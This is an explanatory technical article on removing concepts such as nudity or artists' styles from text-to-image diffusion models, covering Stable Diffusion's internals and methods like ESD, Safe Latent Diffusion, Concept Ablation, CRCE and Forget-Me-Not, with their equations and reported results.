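# Cutting the link between concept words and images in text-to-image models: ESD, UCE, Receler, Forget-Me-Not and Diff-QuickFix

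## How a word in a prompt shapes the image, and what it means to cut the link

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Concept erasure means changing such a model after training so that it no longer generates a target concept, which may be an object, a person, an artist's style or a kind of content such as nudity. The words or word-pieces that name the target concept in a prompt are its concept tokens, or triggers. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose code and trained weights anyone can download. Version 1.4 was still a standard test model in 2026.

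ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), Forget-Me-Not, UCE (Unified Concept Editing), Diff-QuickFix and Receler each alter some part of the process that turns concept tokens into an image. Which part a method alters strongly affects what it can remove and what else it damages.

Concept erasure differs slightly from machine unlearning. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), reserves the term "machine unlearning" for attempts to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Nobody can list the examples that taught a model nudity or a painter's style. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ESD, notes that the model may have learned such a concept from a large and unknown part of its training set. ESD therefore starts from the concept's name.

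### From the prompt to the picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to images and teach a network, the denoiser, to predict that noise. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues put the training of the strongest pixel-based models at hundreds of GPU days. Their design works instead on a compressed version of the image, the latent. A separate network, the autoencoder, converts images to latents and back. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it shrinks a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to a latent of 16,384.

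Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, uses code to trace how the model processes the prompt "A picture of a puppy". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408 words and word-pieces. "Puppy" is a single token, number 6829, though a rarer name may need several. The tokenizer puts a start marker in front and pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77 tokens with copies of an end-of-text marker. Each token receives a vector of 768 numbers from a lookup table, plus a second vector that encodes its position.

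These 77 vectors go into the text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion used the encoder unchanged. The model card for CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, an earlier release in the same series, describes it as fixed and pretrained. The denoiser therefore learned to use the vectors CLIP already produced. The encoder's output is again 77 vectors of 768 numbers, called the prompt vectors, and the rest of the model receives no other information about the text.

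Each vector in an encoded prompt can carry information about other words as well as its own. The text encoder is a transformer, a network in which each position takes in information from others. CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, so a token can take in information from the tokens before it but not from those after it. In "A picture of a puppy", the vector for "picture" therefore contains nothing about the puppy, but the 71 end markers come after "puppy" and each can carry some of its meaning. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt filter, SafeGuider, that relies on the end marker as a "semantic aggregator" to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This spread of meaning across vectors complicates erasure, because an edit that neutralises only the vector at the word "puppy" may leave the concept in dozens of others.

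The prompt vectors enter the denoiser, a network of the U-Net type, through its cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,c,\qquad V=W_V\,c.$$

$c$ stands for the prompt vectors, $z_t$ for the noisy latent at step $t$, $\varphi(z_t)$ for the image features the U-Net computes from it, and $d$ for the length of a query or key. The three matrices $W$ are learned. Every position in the image features gets a query, and every token gets a key and a value. The product of a query and a key is the score for that pair. The softmax turns the 77 scores at each position into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output at that position is the weighted average of the 77 values. Roughly, a token's key determines where in the picture it has influence,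 and its value determines what it contributes there.

This formula shows two of the reasons erasure is difficult. The weights at each position add up to one, so any attention that an edit takes away from "puppy" has to go to other tokens, including the end markers. The same $W_K$ and $W_V$ also multiply every token's vector, so an edit that changes the value of one word changes others too. Suppose an editor adds $u\,c_p^{\top}$ to $W_V$, where $c_p$ is the vector for "puppy" and $u$ is a chosen direction. The value of any other token, with vector $c'$, then shifts by $u\,(c_p^{\top}c')$. This shift is small for a word whose vector has little in common with that of "puppy", but it may be large for "dog".

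The denoiser also contains self-attention layers, which don't use the prompt directly because their queries, keys and values all come from the image features. Gandikota and colleagues compare two similar pictures of a car, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". What cross-attention contributed depended on the word, but self-attention helped form the car in both pictures. A model can therefore hold a good deal of visual knowledge about a concept outside the layers that connect the concept to its name.

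One more operation decides how strongly the prompt counts. At each step the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combines the two predictions by classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

The first term is the unconditional prediction, and the bracket is the difference that the prompt makes. With $\alpha=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Calvin University's notebook sets $\alpha$ to 7.5, which amplifies the difference. The empty prompt gives sensible results because the developers left out the text for about a tenth of the examples in the last stage of training. A negative $\alpha$ moves the prediction away from what the prompt describes. This is called negative guidance, and ESD uses it as a training signal. After the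 last step (one demonstration in the notebook uses 30 steps), the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into the finished picture.

### Where an edit can act

An editor can intervene at any stage of this route. The table lists the five methods in the order that the prompt reaches the parts they act on.

| Place on the route | Method | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Diff-QuickFix | Recomputes one projection matrix in the encoder's first self-attention layer, so that the concept's words yield the vectors of a harmless concept |
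| Key and value projections | UCE | Recomputes $W_K$ and $W_V$ with a formula, so that the concept's words yield the keys and values of a harmless concept |
| Attention weights | Forget-Me-Not | Trains the cross-attention layers until the image features give less weight to the concept's words |
| Cross-attention output | Receler | Adds a small trained module after cross-attention and leaves the original weights alone |
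| Whole denoiser | ESD | Trains the noise prediction away from the concept, changing either the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) or the other layers (ESD-u) |

The harmless concept to which an edit redirects the target is the anchor concept: "art" might serve for an artist's name.

Kim and Qi (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that an edited text encoder can be moved to another image model that uses the same encoder. An edit to the denoiser applies only to the model it was made in. But editing the encoder can only change what reaches the denoiser through the text, so the denoiser keeps everything it has learned about how the concept looks.

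Kim and Qi's formal aim is that the edited model should return no image typical of the target concept when given a prompt that includes it. Read strictly, this covers only prompts that include the concept, so a model could meet it and still draw a bloody scene when a user asks for spilled red paint. Huang and colleagues build their paper around this sort of case. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the edit. An artist who wants a model to stop responding to her name may be content with a cut between name and style, but someone who wants to prevent nude images will not be content if a different wording still produces them.

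All the methods also assume that a model stores concepts at least partly separately, as Xie and colleagues point out. An edit can have good locality, meaning that it leaves everything except the target unchanged, only if the target doesn't overlap with other concepts. In their example, a crude edit aimed at one dog breed, the English springer spaniel, may suppress dogs in general.

### Why developers edit the weights

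Checking the output would be simpler than changing the weights, and the first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored a picture when a detector flagged it. But because the code and weights were also public, a user could easily disable the filter, as Gandikota and colleagues observe. Methods that steer the model during generation have the same weakness. Safe Latent Diffusion, the best known of these early methods, adds a safety term to the guidance formula, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the term out.

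Another option is to keep the unwanted images out of the training data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours by the figure that Gandikota and colleagues cite. They ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0, a little over half as many.

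The filtering may not account for all of that reduction, because version 2 also has a different text encoder (OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 in place of CLIP ViT-L/14). Gandikota and colleagues argue more generally that such training runs are too expensive to repeat often enough to learn which change in the data caused which change in the model. They also mention users' reports that the filtering may have reduced image quality. Stability AI advised against using the version 2 weights in products without additional safety mechanisms.

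Editing a finished model avoids most of this expense. ESD needs 1,000 training steps with one example each and no new images. Copies of the edited weights also keep the change, and there is no separate component to switch off. However, Kim and Qi list attacks that bring erased concepts back, several of which work through the prompt and need no access to the denoiser. The claim by Gandikota and colleagues that even a user with access to the weights cannot circumvent the erasure is therefore too strong.

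The case for editing weights is also weaker when a company runs the model on its own servers, since users cannot remove its filters. Huang and colleagues argue that such a company would prefer to intervene during generation, because repeated retraining or pruning costs too much and risks lowering overall image quality. They are proposing a method of that kind, but their argument still seems right. Editing weights is mainly useful for models that developers release for others to run.

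### "Trigger-specific pathway disruption" and other classifications

The phrase "trigger-specific pathway disruption" comes from the same July 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues. They use it for methods that weaken the link between known unsafe words and unsafe images, and they contrast it with two other approaches. "Input-space semantic sanitization" filters prompts or retrains the text encoder so that unsafe text loses its meaning. "Structural feature pruning" targets visual features, removing or suppressing the neurons, attention heads or feature directions that are most active when the model draws the harmful content.

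All five methods in the table fall under the label. So do Safe Latent Diffusion and SDID, although neither changes any weights; SDID shifts the denoiser's internal features during generation. On this account, all these methods rely on the user naming the unwanted thing in one of the expected ways. A prompt that produces the same picture with innocent words, which Huang and colleagues call a visual synonym attack, may bypass the edited part.

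The label is useful, but it serves an argument for the authors' own defence, and some methods fit it better than others. Diff-QuickFix edits the text encoder, which is where the sanitization group is supposed to work. ESD-u fits even less well. It leaves cross-attention unchanged, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity because they want the effect not to depend on the words of the prompt. Whether it achieves this has to be measured. CAD, which suppresses attention heads, is classed as pruning. It is better to treat the label as a hypothesis about how these methods fail than as a description of how they all work.

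Two surveys from 2025 classify much of the same material differently. Kim and Qi first group methods by how they compute the change. ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Receler are fine-tuning methods, which adjust weights gradually through training. UCE is a closed-form method, which solves for the new weights in a single calculation. The remaining class consists of interventions during generation. Xie and colleagues first group methods by the part of the model they edit, and also by optimisation strategy and kind of concept. They place ESD-x, Forget-Me-Not and UCE at the level of cross-attention, and ESD-u and Receler at the level of the U-Net, even though Receler's module sits directly behind the cross-attention layers.

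Neither classification includes Diff-QuickFix. By the surveys' criteria, it would be a closed-form edit of the text encoder, in the same group as ReFACT.

Xie and colleagues conclude from their scheme that edits near the text generally take little computation and are portable but sensitive to rewording, while edits deep in the denoiser hold up better but take more computation. This is plausible given how the model works, but their supporting ratings are qualitative and not fully consistent. They rate the effectiveness of training the denoiser with an erasure loss as "moderate" in one table and "high" in the other.

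### How researchers measure an edit

The most direct measure is the unsafe-output rate, the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds the target. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the prompts are not adversarial. The surveys define an "erasure success rate" that counts the pictures in which a classifier still finds the erased concept, so a lower rate means a more successful erasure.

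Any such rate depends on the detector and its settings. Huang and colleagues use NudeNet, a program that finds and labels body parts, and count a picture as unsafe if NudeNet detects anything on their list with a confidence above 0.5. The list includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies as well as genitals, so a picture of someone on a beach could easily count. The rates can still be used to compare methods within one paper, but it is unwise to compare rates from different papers.

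The choice of prompts matters just as much. Many prompts in I2P are implicit, meaning that they lead to the target concept without naming it, which is why Gandikota and colleagues chose the set to test whether an edit removes nudity globally. Huang and colleagues instead use I2P as their collection of "explicit" prompts, in contrast to visual synonyms. They keep only prompts whose listed "inappropriate percentage" is at least 0.5, and draw 300 for nudity and 300 for violence from these. Two papers that report results "on I2P" may therefore have tested rather different things. An edit's robustness is how far it holds when the prompt departs from the wording used in the edit. Tests of robustness often add prompts that an optimisation program has constructed to bring the concept back.

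For what the model should keep, the usual test material is MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of pictures, typically the model's output for COCO captions and real COCO photographs. An image classifier called Inception converts every picture into a vector of features, and the formula then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

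$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means the images are more alike. Small samples inflate the score, so an edited model's FID means little without the unedited model's score from the same test. With 1,000 captions, Huang and colleagues get 68.58 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before any edit. FID also doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so a model that drew excellent pictures of the wrong things could score well.

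The CLIP score covers that gap. CLIP turns the image and its prompt into one vector each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. Higher is better, and the unedited model scores 30.85 on the same captions. Both numbers are averages over everyday scenes, such as kitchens and buses, so they would probably not show whether an edit aimed at Van Gogh had also ruined Monet. Xie and colleagues therefore treat locality as a separate quantity. Researchers measure it on concepts close to the target by comparing classification accuracy or agreement with the prompt before and after the edit.

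LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two individual images. It passes both through a trained vision network and measures the distance between their internal features, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score zero. Erasure researchers usually compare images generated before and after the edit from the same prompt and random seed, which fixes the starting noise. A low score is desirable for any prompt unrelated to the target. For prompts that name the target, a high score means the image has changed, but the change may be to the background or pose, with the target still visible.

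## ESD: retraining the model to steer away from a named concept

ESD changes the denoiser's weights so that its prediction for the target concept points away from that concept. The editor supplies only a name, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh". The original model provides everything else needed for training.

### From a probability to a training target

Gandikota and colleagues begin with the probabilities that the original model assigns to images. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability of generating an image $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ the probability that the concept $c$ describes that image. They want the edited model, with weights $\theta$, to follow

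$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The division makes images that show the concept less probable, and the power $\eta$ sets how much less. Suppose two images start out equally probable, and the concept describes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. With $\eta=1$, the second image becomes nine times as probable as the first, and with $\eta=3$, it becomes 729 times as probable.

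Nobody has to build a classifier to obtain $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$. By Bayes' rule it equals $P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P_{\theta^*}(x)$, and a text-to-image model already represents images with and without a prompt. Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image removes $P(c)$, which is the same for every image, and leaves

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right].$$

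These gradients, known as scores, give the direction in which an image becomes more probable. At any given noise level, a diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of the score multiplied by a constant. The constant is the same in every term and drops out, so the target for the edited denoiser is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

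This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with $\alpha=-\eta$. For example, if the original model's prediction were a single number, 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, the name would contribute 0.3. The target would be $0.2-0.3=-0.1$ at $\eta=1$ and $0.2-0.9=-0.7$ at $\eta=3$.

Ordinary guidance amplifies this push when someone generates an image with the edited model. At the usual strength of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction would be $0.2+7.5\times0.3=2.45$. If the edited model had learned the $\eta=1$ target perfectly and still predicted 0.2 for the empty prompt, its guided prediction would be $-2.05$.

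The method works only if the bracketed difference represents the concept. To test this, Gandikota and colleagues amplified the difference tenfold for several prompts and passed it through the autoencoder's decoder. The resulting images showed recognisable patterns of the style or object in the prompt.

### The training loop

Training uses two copies of the denoiser, one frozen at the original weights and one that changes. At each step the changing copy receives the concept's name as its prompt and turns pure noise into a partly denoised latent. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the name and with an empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. The changing copy then makes its own prediction with the name, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to bring this closer to the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a baseline, writes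 the loss out in full:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Because the model makes its own examples, nobody has to collect pictures of nudity or violence in order to erase them.

The original recipe trains for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but later papers that use ESD as a baseline don't always follow it. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 steps at $10^{-4}$. The "ESD" results in two papers may therefore come from edits of rather different strength.

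ESD's derivation makes the concept less probable in everything the model generates, but its training loss covers only the prediction for one prompt, the concept's name. The loss has no term for other wordings that should also lose the concept, or for other concepts that should survive. The effect on both depends on how the change spreads through the weights, and therefore on which weights the editor allows to change.

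### ESD-x and ESD-u

ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. A number after the name is the value of $\eta$, so ESD-u-3 is ESD-u with $\eta=3$.

Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with both ESD-x and ESD-u. ESD-x removed it when the prompt contained his name and had little effect on other painters' styles. ESD-u also removed features of his style from images in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues expect some artists to want their styles kept and others to want theirs removed, so they recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and reserve ESD-u for concepts such as nudity.

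Only ESD-x is strictly "trigger-specific", since it has little effect when nothing in the prompt resembles the concept's name. ESD-u is meant to work even without the name in the prompt, but the loss doesn't ensure this because all the training examples include the name.

Results on the I2P prompts give some evidence that it does. Two detectors together flagged 35% of the original model's pictures for the sexual prompts as inappropriate. After "nudity" was erased at $\eta=3$, they flagged 23% for ESD-x and 12% for ESD-u. Both edits had the same target and strength, so the difference comes from the choice of layers.

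Even ESD-x partly erases a concept under names other than the one it targets. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by its usual name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38, about half as many, from the edited models. The text encoder gives related phrases related vectors, so an edit aimed at one phrase partly affects the others.

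Some later papers describe ESD-u as training the entire U-Net, which isn't how Gandikota and colleagues defined it. One of them, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), prefers ESD-x because ESD-u can seriously degrade the concepts that should remain. If the experiments behind such remarks did train every layer, they are weaker evidence about ESD-u as originally defined.

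### The same guidance during generation

Negative guidance is older than ESD. Users of Stable Diffusion had long typed unwanted things into a "negative prompt", whose prediction takes the place of the empty-prompt prediction in the guidance formula. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, developed a more selective version, SLD. It runs the denoiser three times per step: with an empty prompt, with the user's prompt $p$, and with a text $S$ that describes what to avoid. The combined prediction is

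$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\right],$$

$$\gamma=\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right].$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent. SLD compares the prediction for the user's prompt with the prediction for $S$, and sets $\mu$ to zero wherever the first exceeds the second by a chosen threshold or more. Elsewhere, $\mu$ grows with the distance between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1. This can leave most of a harmless picture unchanged. A warm-up period delays the correction until the composition has formed, and a momentum term strengthens it wherever it keeps pointing in the same direction.

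The default $S$ is a list of 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues offered four strengths and tested them on I2P, a prompt set introduced in the same paper, with ten images per prompt. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% as the strength increased. A plain negative prompt lowered it to 18%. They estimate that their detectors wrongly flag about as many pictures as they still flagged at the strongest setting, so that setting may have removed nearly all the inappropriate pictures.

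Image quality suffered somewhat, with FID on COCO captions rising from 14.43 to 18.76 at the strongest setting. Schramowski and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures made with and without SLD, and about 63% rated the SLD picture as equal or better in quality. Because this figure includes ties, it doesn't support their interpretation that people slightly preferred SLD.

SLD lets an operator change the list of unwanted concepts or the strength of the correction at any time, but it requires a third run of the denoiser in every step. ESD computes the correction during training, so it adds no computation to generation. Both methods work only if the model has learned the unwanted concept. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, since a model trained without them couldn't steer away from such material.

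### Results for styles, nudity and objects

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on the styles of four contemporary artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and of the series "Ajin: Demi-Human". Thirteen participants gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, they saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made a sixth image. The unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16) and below real works by the same artist (3.85).

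| Method | Rating when the editor erased this artist | Rating when the editor erased a different artist |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| SLD (medium strength) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |

ESD-x did best on both counts. But its rating of 1.12 is far below the 3.16 for a similar human artist, so the edit must have removed more than the traits that distinguish one painter from another. Any change that makes a picture look wrong, including a loss of quality, also lowers the rating. Every prompt named the artist, as in "Art by [artist]", so the study tested only whether the name still produced the style.

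Gandikota and colleagues' claim that ESD-x doesn't interfere with other styles is a little too strong, since 2.92 is below the unedited model's 3.21. Their LPIPS measurements also suggest some interference. Across ten erased styles, pictures in the erased style changed by 0.375 on average, and pictures in other styles by 0.21. The edit therefore affected other styles too, though it didn't necessarily make them worse by that much, because LPIPS counts every visible change.

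Training ESD-u at $\eta=1$ on the single word "nudity" reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134, with one image generated for each I2P prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417 such images.

The comparison with SLD is less clear. In I2P's sexual category, ESD-u-1 reduced the share of inappropriate pictures to 16%, against 14% for SLD at medium strength and 6% at maximum. The edit had little effect on concepts it didn't target, lowering the rate for violence only from 43% to 37%. When Gandikota and colleagues used SLD's list of 20 terms as the concept to erase, the rate for violence fell to 24%, about the same as SLD's 23% at medium strength. So ESD can handle a broad list in one edit, at least roughly.

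Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They trained a separate model to erase each class, generated 500 images per class and labelled them with an image classifier. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in 78.2% of images before the edit and 12.6% after. Accuracy on the other nine classes, which should have stayed the same, fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

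Results varied widely between classes. Erasing "French horn" reduced French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also reduced the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" only reduced churches from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edited model left out crosses but still drew the buildings. Similarly, another model left out the ribs of parachutes but still drew the parachutes. Negative guidance seems to act most strongly on whatever distinguishes a concept from an average picture, which for a church may be the cross.

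The harm to other classes is also hard to explain by similarity. A French horn has little in common with a garbage truck or a fish, yet erasing it reduced accuracy on the other classes by about a third. ESD-u changes layers that help draw every image, and its loss has no term for preserving other concepts.

### The choice of η

Gandikota and colleagues varied $\eta$ for the nudity edit and measured the effect on Imagenette objects, with 1,000 images per class. The table also includes their I2P rates for the sexual category and their FID scores on 30,000 COCO captions.

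| Model | Nudity removed | Loss of object accuracy | Inappropriate pictures, sexual category | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 35% | 14.50 |
| ESD-u-1 | 83% | 7% | 16% | 13.68 |
| ESD-u-3 | 88% | 14% | 12% | 17.27 |
| ESD-u-10 | 92% | 34% | 8% | not reported |

Raising $\eta$ from 3 to 10 removes only about 30 more of the original 796 nude images but more than doubles the loss of object accuracy. In the single-number example, $\eta=10$ would set a target of $-2.8$ where the original model predicted 0.2 and 0.5, so it isn't surprising that such training disturbs the rest of the model. An editor who needs nudity to be very rare would probably do better to combine a moderate $\eta$ with an output filter that users can't switch off.

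FID improved at $\eta=1$, although the same edit had reduced object accuracy by 7%. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that removing nudity brought the model's output closer to COCO, which contains none. The CLIP score hardly changed, from 0.1592 for the original model to 0.1585 for ESD-u-1 on the scale used in this test. The real photographs scored lower than either, at 0.1561.

### Training towards an anchor concept

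ESD's training target steers the model away from a concept but doesn't specify what to generate instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for this, saying that it tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout and meaning of pictures unrelated to that concept.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, choose the destination in advance. Their method, Concept Ablation, appeared at about the same time as ESD and trains the model to treat the target as an anchor concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" (a particular famous cat) gives an ordinary cat and "Van Gogh" gives an ordinary painting. Formally, they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the pictures for the anchor and the pictures for the target. Each denoising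 step draws from a normal distribution of fixed variance, so the divergence reduces to a difference between two noise predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\lVert\text{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{anchor}},t)\right)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{target}},t)\right\rVert\right].$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight for the noise level, and "sg" (stop gradient) means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. If the model predicts 0.4 for "cat" and 0.5 for "Grumpy Cat", the new target is 0.4, whereas ESD would have set it at $-0.1$. There is no $\eta$ to choose, and the target is always a prediction the model already makes for an ordinary kind of picture.

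Concept Ablation needs more preparation than ESD. For Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Training then took about five minutes. As an alternative, they tried making the model worse at the target concept by maximising its training loss, but this produced noisy images and damaged similar concepts.

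With the anchor, FID on COCO rose only from 16.35 to 16.99, and the model preserved neighbouring concepts better than with SLD or negative prompts. Removing Van Gogh still sometimes made pictures in Monet's style worse.

When Kumari and colleagues trained only the text embedding, a slightly misspelled name still brought the concept back, but training cross-attention withstood such misspellings. Even a model without Van Gogh's style could still produce "The Starry Night" when prompted with its title. Conversely, when Gandikota and colleagues erased only "The Starry Night", using a variant of ESD that trains on a given picture, Van Gogh's style in general hardly changed. The model evidently connects the painter's name and the painting's title to overlapping images by partly separate routes, and an editor has to find and cut each one. Kumari and colleagues also acknowledge that someone with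 the weights can train the concept back in.

Negative guidance may also be a poor target for a concept as widespread as nudity. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that ESD leaves so much nudity behind because of this target rather than the choice of layers, and notes that SLD and negative prompts have similar limits. The choice of layers must also matter, because ESD-u left about half as many inappropriate pictures as ESD-x with the same guidance. But a different target might have made ESD-x's cross-attention edit good enough, and Gandikota and colleagues didn't test one.

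### Synonyms and neighbours

An anchor specifies what should replace the target, but not which other phrases should also lose the concept or which similar concepts need protection. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for both to ESD's loss.

CRCE argues that the text encoder's measure of similarity is a bad guide to which concepts an edit should affect. In CLIP's space, "dog" is 0.419 from "cat" but 0.539 from "guide dog", so an edit that spreads to nearby vectors would reach cats before guide dogs. CRCE instead uses a large language model to list 15 other expressions for the target and 15 similar things to keep, each with a certainty between 0.2 and 1. For "horse", the first list includes "mare" and the second includes "zebra".

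At each training step CRCE draws five expressions $c'$ from the first list and three concepts $r$ from the second. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c'}w_{c'}\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c')-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\rVert^2+\frac{1}{3}\sum_{r}w_r\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\right\rVert^2,$$

where the weights $w$ are the certainties. The middle term trains the synonyms towards the same negative target as the name. The last term penalises any change in the predictions for the neighbours.

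Xue and colleagues compared CRCE with ESD-x on 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. They held back a third of each list from training and had a vision-language model judge whether a picture showed the concept. The results for objects were as follows.

| Model | Target still recognised | Unseen synonyms still recognised | Unseen neighbours still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
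| ESD-x | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

ESD-x almost eliminated the named object, but many of its synonyms still produced it, and the score on neighbouring concepts fell by about eleven points. When the erased concept was a celebrity, recognition of other famous people fell further, from 93.2% to 68.4%, but with CRCE it fell only to 87.0%.

The improvement on neighbours looks solid, but the one on synonyms is less certain. Xue and colleagues chose five synonyms and three neighbours per step after trying sixteen combinations, and their main figures for objects come from that search. Most of the other combinations left between 31% and 38% of unseen synonyms recognisable, not much better than ESD-x. Only the four combinations with equal numbers of synonyms and neighbours did worse than ESD-x, at 48% to 56%. One of each did as badly as ten of each, which doesn't fit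 the paper's explanation that too many examples interfere with one another.

Erasing a list of synonyms can also remove other concepts by accident. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, their list included "Gotham City antagonist". Stable Diffusion associates Gotham City so strongly with Batman that the edited model could no longer draw him either.

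## Forget-Me-Not: lowering the attention paid to the concept's words

ESD, Concept Ablation and CRCE all train the denoiser towards a new noise prediction. Forget-Me-Not instead trains it to lower the attention from its image features to the concept's words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this attention re-steering.

In the revised version of their paper, from a 2024 workshop, Zhang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of Elon Musk" and set the attention to his name to zero during generation. The model drew a different man. Forget-Me-Not applies the same basic idea by adjusting the model's parameters, so that the name gets little attention without any intervention during generation.

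### The loss and the training steps

The attention weights in a cross-attention layer form a map $A$, with a row for each position in the image features and a column for each token. If the concept's words occupy columns $i$ to $j$, the loss for that layer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{p}\sum_{k=i}^{j}A_{pk}^{2},$$

where $p$ runs over the positions. Zhang and colleagues add this up over all 16 cross-attention layers of the U-Net. Because of the square, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss and a weight of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. Training therefore acts mainly on the parts of the picture where the name counts most.

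The editor also needs a few reference images of the concept, either real or generated by the model. At each step, the training program picks one, adds a random amount of noise and runs the denoiser on it with a prompt that names the concept. It then collects the attention maps, computes the loss and changes the parameters to lower it. The loss has no term for what the model should draw instead or for preserving other concepts.

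The reference images matter because attention depends on the picture as well as the word. Training on pictures of Musk reduces the model's attention to his name when the half-finished image already looks like him. In the notes to their code, Zhang and colleagues suggest that, when the concept is a person, the face can be segmented and only the attention weights at its pixels counted.

Attention weights come from queries and keys, so the loss does not directly change a layer's values. If the image features attended to a word after the edit, the word may therefore contribute largely what it did before.

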